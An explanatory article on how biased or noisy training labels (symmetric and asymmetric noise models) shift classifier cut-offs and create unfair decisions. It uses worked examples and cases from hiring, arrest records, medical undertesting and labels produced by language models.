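# Symmetric and asymmetric label noise: how biased training labels lead to unfair decisions

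## What label bias is and how a classifier learns from it

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes, such as job applicants to interview and applicants to turn away. In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from past examples. Each example pairs a description of a person with a label, which is the recorded answer for that person. Label bias means that the errors in these labels differ in rate or direction between groups of people. A classifier that learns from biased labels tends to repeat their errors, and it can then turn away qualified members of one group.

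Hiring is the usual example. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes an automated résumé scorer that learns from the scores a biased hiring manager gave to earlier applicants. The training data includes each résumé and the manager's score, but not whether the applicant could have done the job, so a scorer that matches the manager perfectly also marks one group down.

Real firms' records have a similar gap. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) built a screening model from a Fortune 500 firm's hiring outcomes. They could see those outcomes only for applicants whom recruiters had chosen to interview, and job performance only for a small subset of those hired. They estimated that the firm would hire 32% of the applicants the model picked for interview, compared with 10% of those the recruiters picked. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among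 those interviewed would fall from 9.4% to 4.2%.

That fall does not establish that the labels were wrong. Li and colleagues attribute it to a method that favours groups with a proven track record in the data. A second model, which learned from the same kind of outcome but gave extra credit to applicants it was uncertain about, raised the share to 24.3%. The best-known case, Amazon's recruiting tool, is just as ambiguous. According to Reuters' *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women*, Amazon's models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and by 2015 the company had realised that they did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The common explanation is prejudice in past hiring, but *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) shows that a model can behave like this even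 with correct labels, if its data leave out job-relevant features that correlate with gender. An unfair result alone is therefore weak evidence of label bias.

### True labels and observed labels

The true label is a fact about a person, such as whether they are qualified, and the observed label is what the training data records. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) makes the same distinction and defines label bias as the influence of attributes such as race, age or gender on a label they should not affect. This bias can be unintentional. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) models the labeller as someone who tries to be accurate and whose labels stay as close to the truth as a given amount of bias allows.

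By convention, the positive label, such as "qualified", leads to the favourable decision. Group A is the favoured group and group B the disadvantaged one.

All of this assumes that a true label exists. "Success" in a job is ambiguous, as Isley and colleagues point out, and employers usually observe it only for people they have already hired. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue in the textbook chapter *Classification* that where people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be right to stop using this kind of learning. The mathematical models of label bias set that difficulty aside and assume that each person has a definite true label.

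Label bias also differs from ordinary random error. A clerk who sometimes ticks the wrong box makes mistakes in both directions and for both groups. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, separates the two in a model of recruiters. Bias is a constant pull towards one type of candidate, while noise comes from things like the weather or a sports result. In the model's data, a candidate who was never interviewed looks the same as one who failed the interview, so a biased recruiter who is perfectly consistent produces no evidence that could correct the bias. A biased but inconsistent recruiter occasionally interviews disfavoured candidates, and an algorithm can learn from the ones who pass.

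Cowgill tested the idea at a large company that had trained an algorithm to predict which software engineers would pass its interviews. Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than those picked by both the algorithm and the human screeners. The gains were largest among candidates whom recruiters had rarely chosen but had judged inconsistently. The model predicts that with too little noise, the algorithm would have codified the bias or made it worse.

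### How training turns labels into decisions

In supervised learning, the common way to train a classifier, an engineer collects examples, each with a set of features x, such as education and work history, and an observed label, which is used throughout in place of the true label. A model with adjustable weights converts the features into a score between 0 and 1. The training procedure computes a penalty for the mismatch between the scores and the observed labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty. When the penalty stops falling, the engineer sets a cut-off, and the classifier accepts everyone who scores above it.

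To find the best cut-off, let q(x) be the probability that a person with features x has a positive observed label. If the classifier accepts everybody with those features, it disagrees with the data in a share 1 − q(x) of cases. If it rejects them all, it disagrees in a share q(x). Accepting produces fewer errors when 1 − q(x) is smaller than q(x), that is, when

q(x) > 1/2.

This is the one-half rule, and no classifier that uses the same features can make fewer errors on the observed labels. The rule weights both kinds of mistake equally. An employer who thinks a bad hire is worse than missing a good one would set a higher threshold, as Barocas and colleagues explain.

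Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with features x is qualified. If the labels are correct, q(x) equals p(x), and the classifier accepts people who are more likely than not to be qualified. Wrong labels can make q(x) differ from p(x). The classifier still accepts people whose q(x) is above one half, but the value of p(x) at that threshold, called the effective cut-off, may no longer be one half.

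Suppose 100 applicants have identical features, so a classifier must make the same decision for all of them, and 60 are qualified. With correct labels, accepting everyone produces 40 errors and rejecting everyone produces 60, so the classifier accepts them. If random error flips 10% of the labels among both qualified and unqualified applicants, six qualified applicants lose their positive label and four unqualified applicants gain one. That leaves 58 positive labels, and the classifier still accepts everyone. But if the managers instead wrongly label 12 of the qualified applicants as unqualified and make no other mistakes, the data contain 48 positive labels and 52 negative ones. Rejecting everyone now matches more of the labels, so the classifier rejects all 100 applicants, including the 60 who are qualified.

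Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that when the error rate depends only on the true label and the two error rates add up to less than one, the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the clean labels only in its cutoff on p(x). The cutoff stays at one half unless positives and negatives flip at different rates. People whose p(x) is near one half are the most exposed, since even a small shift in the cutoff can change their decision. Random error at equal rates can still cause wrong decisions in practice. It moved the 100 applicants from 0.60 to 0.58, closer to the cutoff, and a model with limited data will more often place such people on the wrong side.

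Testing the classifier on new data from the same source does not reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same errors. Rejecting the 100 applicants is 52% accurate against the managers' labels but 40% accurate against the truth. Accepting them is 48% accurate against the managers' labels but 60% accurate against the truth. Anyone who chose the policy with the higher measured accuracy would therefore pick the worse one. Wick and colleagues found this reversal in simulated data for which they knew both the biased and the unbiased labels. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones.

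Label bias can shift the decision boundary for one group alone only if the classifier can tell the groups apart. Suppose there are 100 applicants from group A with correct labels and 100 from group B with the managers' omissions, all with the same features. A classifier without access to group membership is trained on 108 positives among 200 people, or 54%, and accepts everyone. Deleting the group column rarely stops a classifier from distinguishing the groups, because other features act as proxies that predict group membership. Barocas and colleagues explain that many features, each only weakly related to gender, can together identify it with high accuracy.

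Isley and colleagues measured how strongly application materials reveal gender, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They left gender out of the data and converted the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into numerical summaries of a kind common in language software. Given a random man and a random woman, a simple model using those summaries could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. After the researchers also removed names, pronouns and other gendered cues from the text, the figure was still 81.3%. They also proved that when the error in the labels depends only on group, the bias a model picks up is proportional to the gap in label error between the groups multiplied by how strongly the features reveal group membership.

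### Measures of fairness

Several measures describe how a classifier treats two groups. Suppose group A has 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the classifier accepts 40 of the qualified applicants and 10 of the 50 unqualified ones. Its true positive rate, the share of qualified applicants it accepts, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants it accepts, is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Group B also has 100 applicants, but only 30 of them are qualified.

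Demographic parity means that both groups have the same acceptance rate, so the classifier would have to accept 50 people from B, as it does from A. Equal opportunity means that both groups have the same true positive rate, which holds if the classifier accepts 24 of B's 30 qualified applicants. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate, so the classifier must also accept 14 of B's 70 unqualified applicants. It would then accept 38 people from B and 50 from A, which violates demographic parity. Calibration means that each score matches the share of people with that score who are in fact qualified, so among 100 people with a score of 0.7, about 70 are qualified.

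*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, partly because demographic parity rules out a classifier that makes no mistakes whenever the groups differ in their share of qualified people. Such a classifier always satisfies equalized odds.

Only demographic parity can be measured without labels. The other measures need the true label, and an auditor who uses the observed label instead may get a misleading result. Calibration is easy to misread because, as Barocas and colleagues show, the score that best predicts a label is automatically calibrated for every group, but to the label it was trained on. In the example of the overlooked applicants, a score of 0.48 exactly matches the 48 recorded positives, although 60 of the 100 people are qualified.

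### An example population with correct labels

Even with perfect labels, the most accurate classifier will generally have different error rates in two groups if the groups differ in their share of qualified people. A gap in true positive rates could then come from label errors or from this difference between the groups. To isolate the effect of the labels, this example uses two identical groups, A and B. Each has 1,000 applicants in five bands of 200, and everyone in a band has the same true probability of being qualified. The table shows the one-half rule's results in each group when every observed label is correct.

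| True probability p(x) | Applicants | Qualified | Decision | Qualified and accepted | Unqualified and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | Reject | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | Reject | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | Accept | 120 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 140 | Accept | 140 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 180 | Accept | 180 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 540 | 600 accepted | 440 | 160 |

In each group of 1,000 applicants, the classifier accepts 600. It accepts 440 of the 540 who are qualified, a true positive rate of 81.5%, and 160 of the 460 who are not, a false positive rate of 34.8%. The other 100 qualified applicants are in the two lowest bands, where the features give too little evidence of their ability, and better labels could not change that. The classifier classifies 740 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, and no rule based on these features is more accurate.

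Both groups have the same acceptance rate and the same error rates, so demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all hold. The scores are also calibrated, since each equals the true probability in its band. This calculation assumes that the classifier has enough data to learn every band's probability exactly and can tell group A from group B.

The groups are identical by construction, so any gap that appears between them after the labels change must come from the labels. A real dataset may not satisfy this assumption of equality. Blum and Stangl also assume that both groups have the same share of qualified people. They concede that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but defend it with cases such as crimes for which arrest rates differ sharply between groups while offending rates are similar. Wick and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call "we're all equal",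 in their simulations. They also tested criminal-justice records in which it did not hold. There, pushing a classifier towards equal selection rates made it less accurate at first, and more accurate only after they had added a good deal of label bias.

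## Choosing the noise model that fits how the labels were made

A noise model uses a few probabilities to describe how errors entered the observed labels. The choice of model matters because some kinds of error change decisions for both groups, while others change them for only one.

### Flip rates and the basic models

Two probabilities, called flip rates, define most of the models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, write them as

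ρ_A = P(observed label positive | group A, true label negative)

ρ_B = P(observed label negative | group B, true label positive).

ρ_A is the rate at which unqualified members of the favoured group, A, receive a positive label, and ρ_B is the rate at which qualified members of the disadvantaged group, B, receive a negative one. In symmetric label bias, a model that Zhang and colleagues trace to Wick and colleagues, the two rates are equal and above zero. In hiring, this means an unqualified candidate from A is as likely to get an offer by mistake as a qualified candidate from B is to miss one.

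Blum and Stangl describe two asymmetric models, in which only B's records suffer. They generate a biased training set in three steps:

1. Draw people at random from the population. Each belongs to B with probability r.
2. Give each person a true label. This is the answer of the best possible classifier for the person's group, except that with probability η it is the opposite, because features rarely settle the matter completely.
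3. Damage the records of B's positives. In "labeling bias", each positive label in B becomes negative with probability ν, which is the same quantity as ρ_B. In "under-representation bias", each positive example in B stays in the data with probability β, the keep rate, and otherwise disappears.

One-sided flipping and missing positives are plainer names for these two versions of step 3. In the mirror case, B's labels are correct and some of A's unqualified members are labelled positive, so ρ_B is zero and ρ_A is not. This case comes from *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of arrest records.

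The table applies each model to 1,000 people from A and 1,000 from B, with 540 qualified people in each group, as in the example population. Every nonzero flip rate is 20%, and the keep rate is 80%.

| Model | A: positive labels | A: negative labels | B: positive labels | B: negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 540 | 460 | 540 | 460 |
| Symmetric label bias | 632 | 368 | 432 | 568 |
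| One-sided flipping | 540 | 460 | 432 | 568 |
| Missing positives | 540 | 460 | 432 | 460 |
| Mirror case | 632 | 368 | 540 | 460 |

Symmetric label bias flips labels at the same rate in both groups, but it gives A 92 undeserved positives and takes 108 deserved ones from B, because A has fewer unqualified people than B has qualified ones. One-sided flipping and missing positives each remove 108 positives from B, but flipping also adds 108 negatives, so the share of B's labels that are positive falls from 54% to 43.2% under flipping and only to 48.4% when the positives go missing.

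Both kinds of damage can occur together. Blum and Stangl's most general version keeps B's positives and negatives at separate rates, then flips a fraction of the remaining positives to negative. If 80% of B's positives and all of its negatives are kept, and labellers then flip a quarter of the remaining positives, B ends up with 324 positive labels and 568 negative ones.

### Where the names mislead

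Most research on label noise defines "symmetric" and "asymmetric" by how errors are spread across classes, not across groups of people. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard definition of symmetric noise, in which, with probability p, a label drawn evenly from all C classes replaces the original. The new label is therefore wrong with probability (C − 1)p/C. With two classes and p = 0.4, 20% of positives turn negative and 20% of negatives turn positive. In asymmetric noise, labels from certain classes are changed to certain others. For example, the experiments in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) moved 40% of the labels in each affected class to a partner class, so some pictures of trucks were labeled "automobile" and some pictures of birds were labeled "airplane".

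Class-symmetric noise at 20% would leave both example groups with 524 positive labels. Symmetric label bias leaves group A with 632 and group B with 432, because A's errors only add positives and B's only remove them. An engineer who tries to correct this bias with a repair method designed for "symmetric noise" in the older sense would wrongly assume that errors run in both directions within each group.

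The term "under-representation" is just as easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues tested their repair method under what they call asymmetric bias, which their appendix links to Blum and Stangl's under-representation bias, where the data lack positive examples from B. But their experiments flipped labels, with ρ_A set to zero and ρ_B to 20% or 40%, which is Blum and Stangl's labeling bias. Their results therefore apply to flipped labels and may not carry over to missing examples. Other researchers distinguish the two. Wick and colleagues treat missing examples as selection bias, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) measures label bias as the share of the disadvantaged group's positives that the experimenters flipped.

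Losing positives from B is also different from having few members of B in the data. Blum and Stangl use separate parameters for B's share of the population, r, and the keep rate, β. If half of B's 1,000 people are removed at random, 270 positives and 230 negatives remain, and the share of positives is still 54%. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, where the taxonomy counts noisy labels as a form of data bias but not a difference in group size alone.

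A small group can still fare badly because a classifier has less data to learn from. Pombal and colleagues cite experiments on synthetic data in which classifiers underestimated a minority's positives more as the minority shrank. More data from the same source can ease that shortage, but it does not help with missing positives, because a source that loses a fifth of B's positives will still lose a fifth of them in a dataset ten times as large.

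### Error rates by group and class

The flip rates cover two of the four mistakes a labeller can make. The general noise model has four error rates, one for each combination of group and true label. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) obtains narrower models by setting some of these rates to zero.

| Model | A, qualified, labelled negative | A, unqualified, labelled positive | B, qualified, labelled negative | B, unqualified, labelled positive |
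|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric label bias | 0 | ρ | ρ | 0 |
| One-sided flipping | 0 | 0 | ρ_B | 0 |
| Mirror case | 0 | ρ_A | 0 | 0 |
| Class-symmetric noise | e | e | e | e |

Missing positives has no row, since every label that remains is correct. It needs keep rates instead.

Real processes often have nonzero error rates in all four cells. In one of Adriaensen and colleagues' examples, a lender turns down 21% of the applicants from a poor neighbourhood who could repay a loan, and random mistakes then flip some share of everyone's records. If that share is 5%, an applicant from the poor neighbourhood who could repay has a 23.9% chance of a negative record (0.21 × 0.95 + 0.79 × 0.05). The other three error rates are 5%.

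Four numbers are enough only if features have no further influence on errors once the group and the true label are known:

P(observed label | true label, group, x) = P(observed label | true label, group).

Under this assumption, a qualified member of B with an outstanding record is as likely to be wrongly labelled negative as a borderline one. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on label correction, distinguishes between noise that is completely random, noise that depends on the true label, and noise that also depends on the features. The assumption is doubtful for the third kind, which is likely whenever labellers judge people by what is in their files.

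Majority voting can make label noise depend more strongly on features. Many datasets take their labels from a majority vote of paid annotators. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) models annotators whose accuracy varies with both group and features. It proves that the gap between groups in the voted labels approaches the true gap as the crowd grows, if enough annotators are reliable. In a small crowd whose members share a bias, voting can increase that bias.

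For example, suppose nine annotators judge independently, and each wrongly rejects clear-cut qualified members of B 20% of the time and borderline ones 60% of the time. The majority is then wrong in about 2% of the clear-cut cases and 73% of the borderline ones, so error rates measured on single annotators would be a poor guide to the errors in this dataset.

### Questions about the history of the labels

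The right noise model cannot be determined from the observed labels alone. A group with 432 positive labels and 568 negative ones may have 540 qualified people, a fifth of whom were wrongly labeled negative, or it may have 432 qualified people and no labeling errors. Adriaensen and colleagues face the same problem, because more than one classifier fits the data equally well if training has to find the error rates and the classifier together. They therefore set the error rates from knowledge of the field or estimate them from a small sample that has both true and observed labels.

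An analyst first has to establish which label is favourable, because ρ_A and ρ_B have no meaning until then. In fraud detection, the label 1 means fraud, which is the unfavourable outcome. An analyst who carries that coding into the definitions above will reverse the direction of every error.

The next question is whether members of A received positive labels they had not earned. If they did, ρ_A is above zero. The model is then two-sided if qualified members of B also lost positive labels, and the mirror case if they did not. Symmetric label bias is the two-sided case with equal rates.

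If A's labels are sound, the analyst should next ask whether B's positives were recorded wrongly or never recorded. A count from outside the dataset can help distinguish the two. If 1,000 members of B applied and the training file holds 892, flipped labels cannot explain the 108 missing records. Finally, the analyst should ask who made the errors and what information they could see, since the answers determine whether one error rate per cell is a reasonable summary.

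### Hiring decisions

Biased hiring can fit several of these models, depending on what the employer recorded. One-sided flipping fits if the labels are a manager's scores and the manager marks down B's candidates but judges A's accurately.

If the labels record who was hired for a fixed number of jobs, each qualified member of B who is rejected frees a place, which may go to an unqualified member of A. When this happens, both flip rates are above zero, but they may differ. In the example population, a ρ_B of 20% frees 108 places. If unqualified members of A take all of them, ρ_A is 108 out of 460, or 23.5%.

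The missing-positives model fits when qualified members of B never enter the records, perhaps because, as Blum and Stangl suggest, they have other options. It fits poorly when the data are job performance records that cover only people the firm hired. Those records leave out B's rejected candidates whether or not they were qualified, so the keep rates for qualified and unqualified members of B are both below one.

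### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Courts use risk assessment tools to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the training labels usually record whether the police arrested the person again. "No new arrest" is the favourable label, and a "qualified" person is one who does not reoffend.

In their 2020 study, Fogliato and colleagues assumed that the police never arrest an innocent person, and that they catch every Black defendant who reoffends but only some of the white defendants who do. White defendants who reoffend without being arrested, whom the researchers call "hidden recidivists", therefore wrongly receive the favourable label. With white defendants as group A, this is the mirror case. The researchers concede that their assumptions are implausible but use them to simplify the mathematics. In reality, some Black offenders also escape arrest, so ρ_A is better read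 as the extra share of offenders missed among white defendants.

The evidence for such a gap is strongest for drug crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. If the police also arrest innocent members of B, ρ_B is above zero too, and the mirror case no longer fits.

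For some violent crimes, the gap is reversed. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as either Black or white. After the researchers accounted for the state, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders. For assault and robbery, they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests in jurisdictions where a larger share of offenders were Black.

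A correction based on the mirror case would therefore push labels for assault and robbery in the wrong direction. A label that pools all new arrests mixes errors of opposite sign, and their size also varies by place and type of offence, so one error rate per group cannot describe them. The FBI data leave out crimes that nobody reported to the police.

### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Hospitals use models that predict which patients have a condition. Developers often take the labels from test results, and untested patients usually count as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) studied what happens when doctors test one group less than another. The favourable label here is "has the condition", assuming that it leads to treatment, so the "qualified" patients are the ill ones.

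If doctors test all of A's ill patients but miss some of B's, an accurate test produces one-sided flipping when untested patients are marked healthy. ρ_B is then the share of B's ill patients who went untested. If a developer deletes untested patients instead, the same medical history requires a different noise model, because both ill and healthy examples from B are now missing. Chang and colleagues explain that developers rarely do this because a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction of patients whom doctors test.

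Disparate censorship, where groups have different overall testing rates, is easy to confuse with undertesting, where doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. A lower testing rate may simply reflect lower risk, and equal overall rates can hide the undertesting of a higher-risk group.

To measure the effect, Chang and colleagues simulated two equally large groups of patients with ten features each. A patient was ill if a risk score based on the features reached 5. Doctors tested everyone whose score reached a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. Untested ill patients were labeled healthy. With the threshold at 5, doctors missed no ill patients. The researchers then raised the threshold in steps to 7 for the higher-risk group only.

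They judged the trained model by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. The gap in AUC between the groups grew from 0.7 to 5.0 percentage points. They also calculated the AUC for ill patients from each group against healthy patients from the other, and the difference between those two AUCs grew from 3.9 to 16.6 points. Raising the threshold for the lower-risk group instead had little effect, because that group had fewer ill patients to miss. The two gaps were then at most 1.0 and 5.7 points.

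In a second simulation, the groups had the same distribution of features. Chang and colleagues' theory predicts no gap in this case, given enough data, if doctors' testing decisions follow true risk within each group. But in the simulated samples the AUC gap still reached 14.3 points at the highest threshold. It reached 22.0 points when two of the ten features related to illness differently in the undertested group. The guarantee therefore offers little protection when data are limited.

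Testing by threshold also violates the assumption of a constant error rate. With a threshold of 6, every ill patient who scores above 6 has a correct label, but nearly every ill patient who scores between 5 and 6 has a wrong one, so an average ρ_B is inaccurate for both groups.

Chang and colleagues compared 337,630 admissions of white patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of hospital records. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The researchers note that this does not prove undertesting, since they did not compare patients of equal risk. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) provides more direct evidence. It estimated the level of risk at which people received a test, which was higher for Black and Hispanic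 people than for white people in most of the US counties studied.

### Labels produced by language models

Developers increasingly have language models label their training data, and these labels can be biased too. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collected more than 4 million yes-or-no judgements from 19 models. In one experiment, the models judged pairs of short texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English. When asked whether the writer sounded professional, the models said yes 77 percentage points less often, on average, for the African American Vernacular English version. When asked whether the writer was hireable, they said yes 30.5 points less often. All 19 models showed a gap in the same direction on both questions, although the test used only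 15 pairs of texts for these questions.

A second experiment kept the dialect constant and changed only the name of the person described. All 19 models favoured Black names over white ones on hireability, by 3.1 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected a form of bias that is easy to audit. On aggressiveness, 18 of the 19 models also gave slightly more "yes" answers for Black names, but the gap averaged only 1.2 points and was statistically significant in just one model. The direction of the error can change with the question and with the cue that reveals the group, so an analyst has to check each label separately.

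Even a clear gap between groups doesn't identify the noise model. If 54% of the writers are truly hireable and only one kind of error occurs in each group, any of three models could explain the 30.5-point gap in hireability: one-sided flipping with ρ_B at 56%, the mirror case with ρ_A at 66%, or symmetric label bias with both rates at 30.5%. The errors also depend on dialect, which is a feature, so they may not affect members of B who write in standard English. An analyst needs texts whose true labels are known to choose between these explanations. Törnberg warns that the usual check, a comparison with human labels on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal these effects.

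## How symmetric flipping moves decisions for both groups

Under symmetric label bias, unqualified members of group A and qualified members of group B have the same chance ρ of receiving a wrong label. The effect is easiest to calculate for a classifier that can distinguish the groups, because it learns each group's labels separately. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) proved in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* that, for such a classifier, errors in B's labels do not change decisions about A unless a fairness rule links decisions about the two groups. The calculation does not apply to a classifier that cannot distinguish the groups.

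### How far the cut-offs move

In group A, a person can have a positive label for two reasons. Either the person is qualified, which has probability p(x), or the person is unqualified and received a positive label by mistake, which has probability ρ(1 − p(x)). The probability of a positive observed label is therefore

q_A(x) = p(x) + ρ(1 − p(x)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)p(x).

In group B, only qualified people have positive labels, and each keeps that label with probability 1 − ρ:

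q_B(x) = (1 − ρ)p(x).

Both equations are special cases of a formula for any pair of error rates within a group, given in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024).

The classifier accepts a person when q(x) is above one half. Solving each equation for p(x) gives the effective cut-offs:

- Group A: p(x) > (1 − 2ρ)/(2(1 − ρ))
- Group B: p(x) > 1/(2(1 − ρ))

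Symmetric flipping at rate ρ lowers A's cut-off from one half by ρ/(2(1 − ρ)) and raises B's by the same amount. The gap between them is ρ/(1 − ρ), which grows faster than ρ, so doubling ρ from 0.2 to 0.4 widens the gap from 0.25 to 0.67. When ρ is one half, the cut-offs reach 0 and 1, and the classifier accepts everyone in A who has any chance of being qualified and nobody in B. One-sided flipping at the same rate would move B's cut-off just as far and leave A's at one half.

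### The effect on the example population

The table shows the results of applying the cut-offs to the example population. Each group has 1,000 applicants, split equally into five bands with true probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A decision counts as correct if it matches the applicant's true label.

| Flip rate ρ | Cut-off, A | Cut-off, B | Accepted, A | Accepted, B | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Correct decisions, A | Correct decisions, B |
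|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 600 | 600 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 740 | 740 |
| 0.1 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 600 | 600 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 740 | 740 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 800 | 400 | 96.3% | 59.3% | 700 | 700 |
| 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 800 | 200 | 96.3% | 33.3% | 700 | 620 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 540 | 460 |

When ρ is 0.2, 52% of the applicants from A in the 0.4 band have positive labels, so the classifier accepts all 200 applicants in the band, although 120 are unqualified. In B, only 48% of the applicants in the 0.6 band have positive labels, so the classifier rejects all 200, although 120 are qualified. The false positive rate is 60.9% in A and 17.4% in B, compared with 34.8% in both groups when the labels are correct.

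Accuracy falls in both groups because accepting people whose p(x) is above one half is the most accurate rule. At ρ = 0.2, each group loses 40 correct decisions per 1,000 applicants, but A gains 200 acceptances, most of which go to unqualified people, while B loses 200, most of which would have gone to qualified people. Accuracy is 70% in both groups, so reporting it alone would hide this difference.

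A flip rate of 0.1 changes no decisions here only because no band has a p(x) between 0.444 and 0.556. The first decisions change when ρ passes one sixth. In a population where p(x) varies continuously, any flip rate above zero would change some decisions.

Equal shifts in the cut-offs can also cause unequal losses of accuracy, because the loss depends on how many people have a true probability in the range that the cut-off crosses. At ρ = 0.4, both cut-offs have moved by a third, but B has 80 fewer correct decisions than A. B's cut-off has risen past the band at 0.7, while A has no band at 0.3 for its falling cut-off to pass.

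### Stricter cut-offs and limited places

Many employers use a cut-off other than one half. In Liao and Naghizadeh's model, a firm gains a fixed amount from each qualified person it accepts and loses a fixed amount on each unqualified one. Its best cut-off is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If the loss is twice the gain, the firm should accept people whose p(x) is above two thirds.

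With a chosen cut-off t, the effective cut-off becomes (t − ρ)/(1 − ρ) in A and t/(1 − ρ) in B. The gap is still ρ/(1 − ρ), but the two cut-offs no longer move by the same amount. B's rises by tρ/(1 − ρ), and A's falls by (1 − t)ρ/(1 − ρ). For the firm that sets t at two thirds, B's cut-off moves twice as far as A's. With correct labels, this firm would accept 400 people from each example group. At ρ = 0.2, its cut-offs are 0.583 in A and 0.833 in B, and it accepts 600 people from A and 200 from B.

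Whatever the cut-off, a member of B receives the same score as a member of A only if the member of B has a higher probability of being qualified, by ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 25 percentage points at ρ = 0.2. Within each group, the scores still rank people correctly. Sharma and Deshpande proved that this kind of flipping preserves the order as long as a group's two error rates add up to less than one.

An employer with a fixed number of places can therefore pick the right people within each group but divide the places wrongly between the groups. Suppose it has 800 places for the 2,000 example applicants and fills them from the top of a single ranking. With correct labels, it takes 400 people from each group, and 640 of the 800 are qualified. With ρ at 0.2, it takes 600 from A and 200 from B, and 620 are qualified. B loses half its places, but the employer loses only 20 qualified hires, which it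 could easily overlook.

### Equal error rates for positives and negatives

Class-symmetric noise, which flips positives and negatives at the same rate within a group, has a very different effect. Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, give the formula. If the error rate is e, then

q(x) = (1 − 2e)p(x) + e.

When p(x) is one half, q(x) is also one half, whatever the error rate. When e is below one half, people above the cut-off stay above it and people below it stay below. With e at 0.2, the scores of the five bands all move towards one half without crossing it, from 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.26, 0.44, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.74.

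This robustness ends when half of the labels are wrong, because every score is then one half and the labels contain no information. The limit is higher with more classes. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) puts it at (K − 1)/K for K classes, or 90% for ten.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that a classifier is optimal for the noisy labels exactly when it is optimal for the clean ones, as long as the noise never changes which label is most likely for a given set of features. Symmetric label bias violates this condition for everyone whose p(x) lies between the new cut-off and one half. In A, these people are more likely to be unqualified but also more likely to have a positive label, and in B the reverse is true.

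These results describe the best possible classifier, and a real training procedure may not find it. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* states two conditions under which it does: unlimited data and a symmetric loss. The loss is the penalty for a mismatch between a score and a label. With two classes, it is symmetric if the penalty L for a score under one label and the penalty for the same score under the opposite label always add up to the same constant K. With an error rate of e, the average penalty is then

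(1 − e)L + e(K − L) = (1 − 2e)L + eK.

This is the original penalty multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the same classifier minimises both.

Class-symmetric noise changes decisions at other cut-offs. A chosen cut-off of t becomes an effective cut-off of (t − e)/(1 − 2e), so a strict employer becomes stricter and a lenient one more lenient. For the firm that uses two thirds, an error rate of 0.2 raises the effective cut-off to 0.778, so it accepts 200 people from each example group instead of 400. The firm rejects more qualified people, but equally many in each group, because the groups are identical and have the same error rate.

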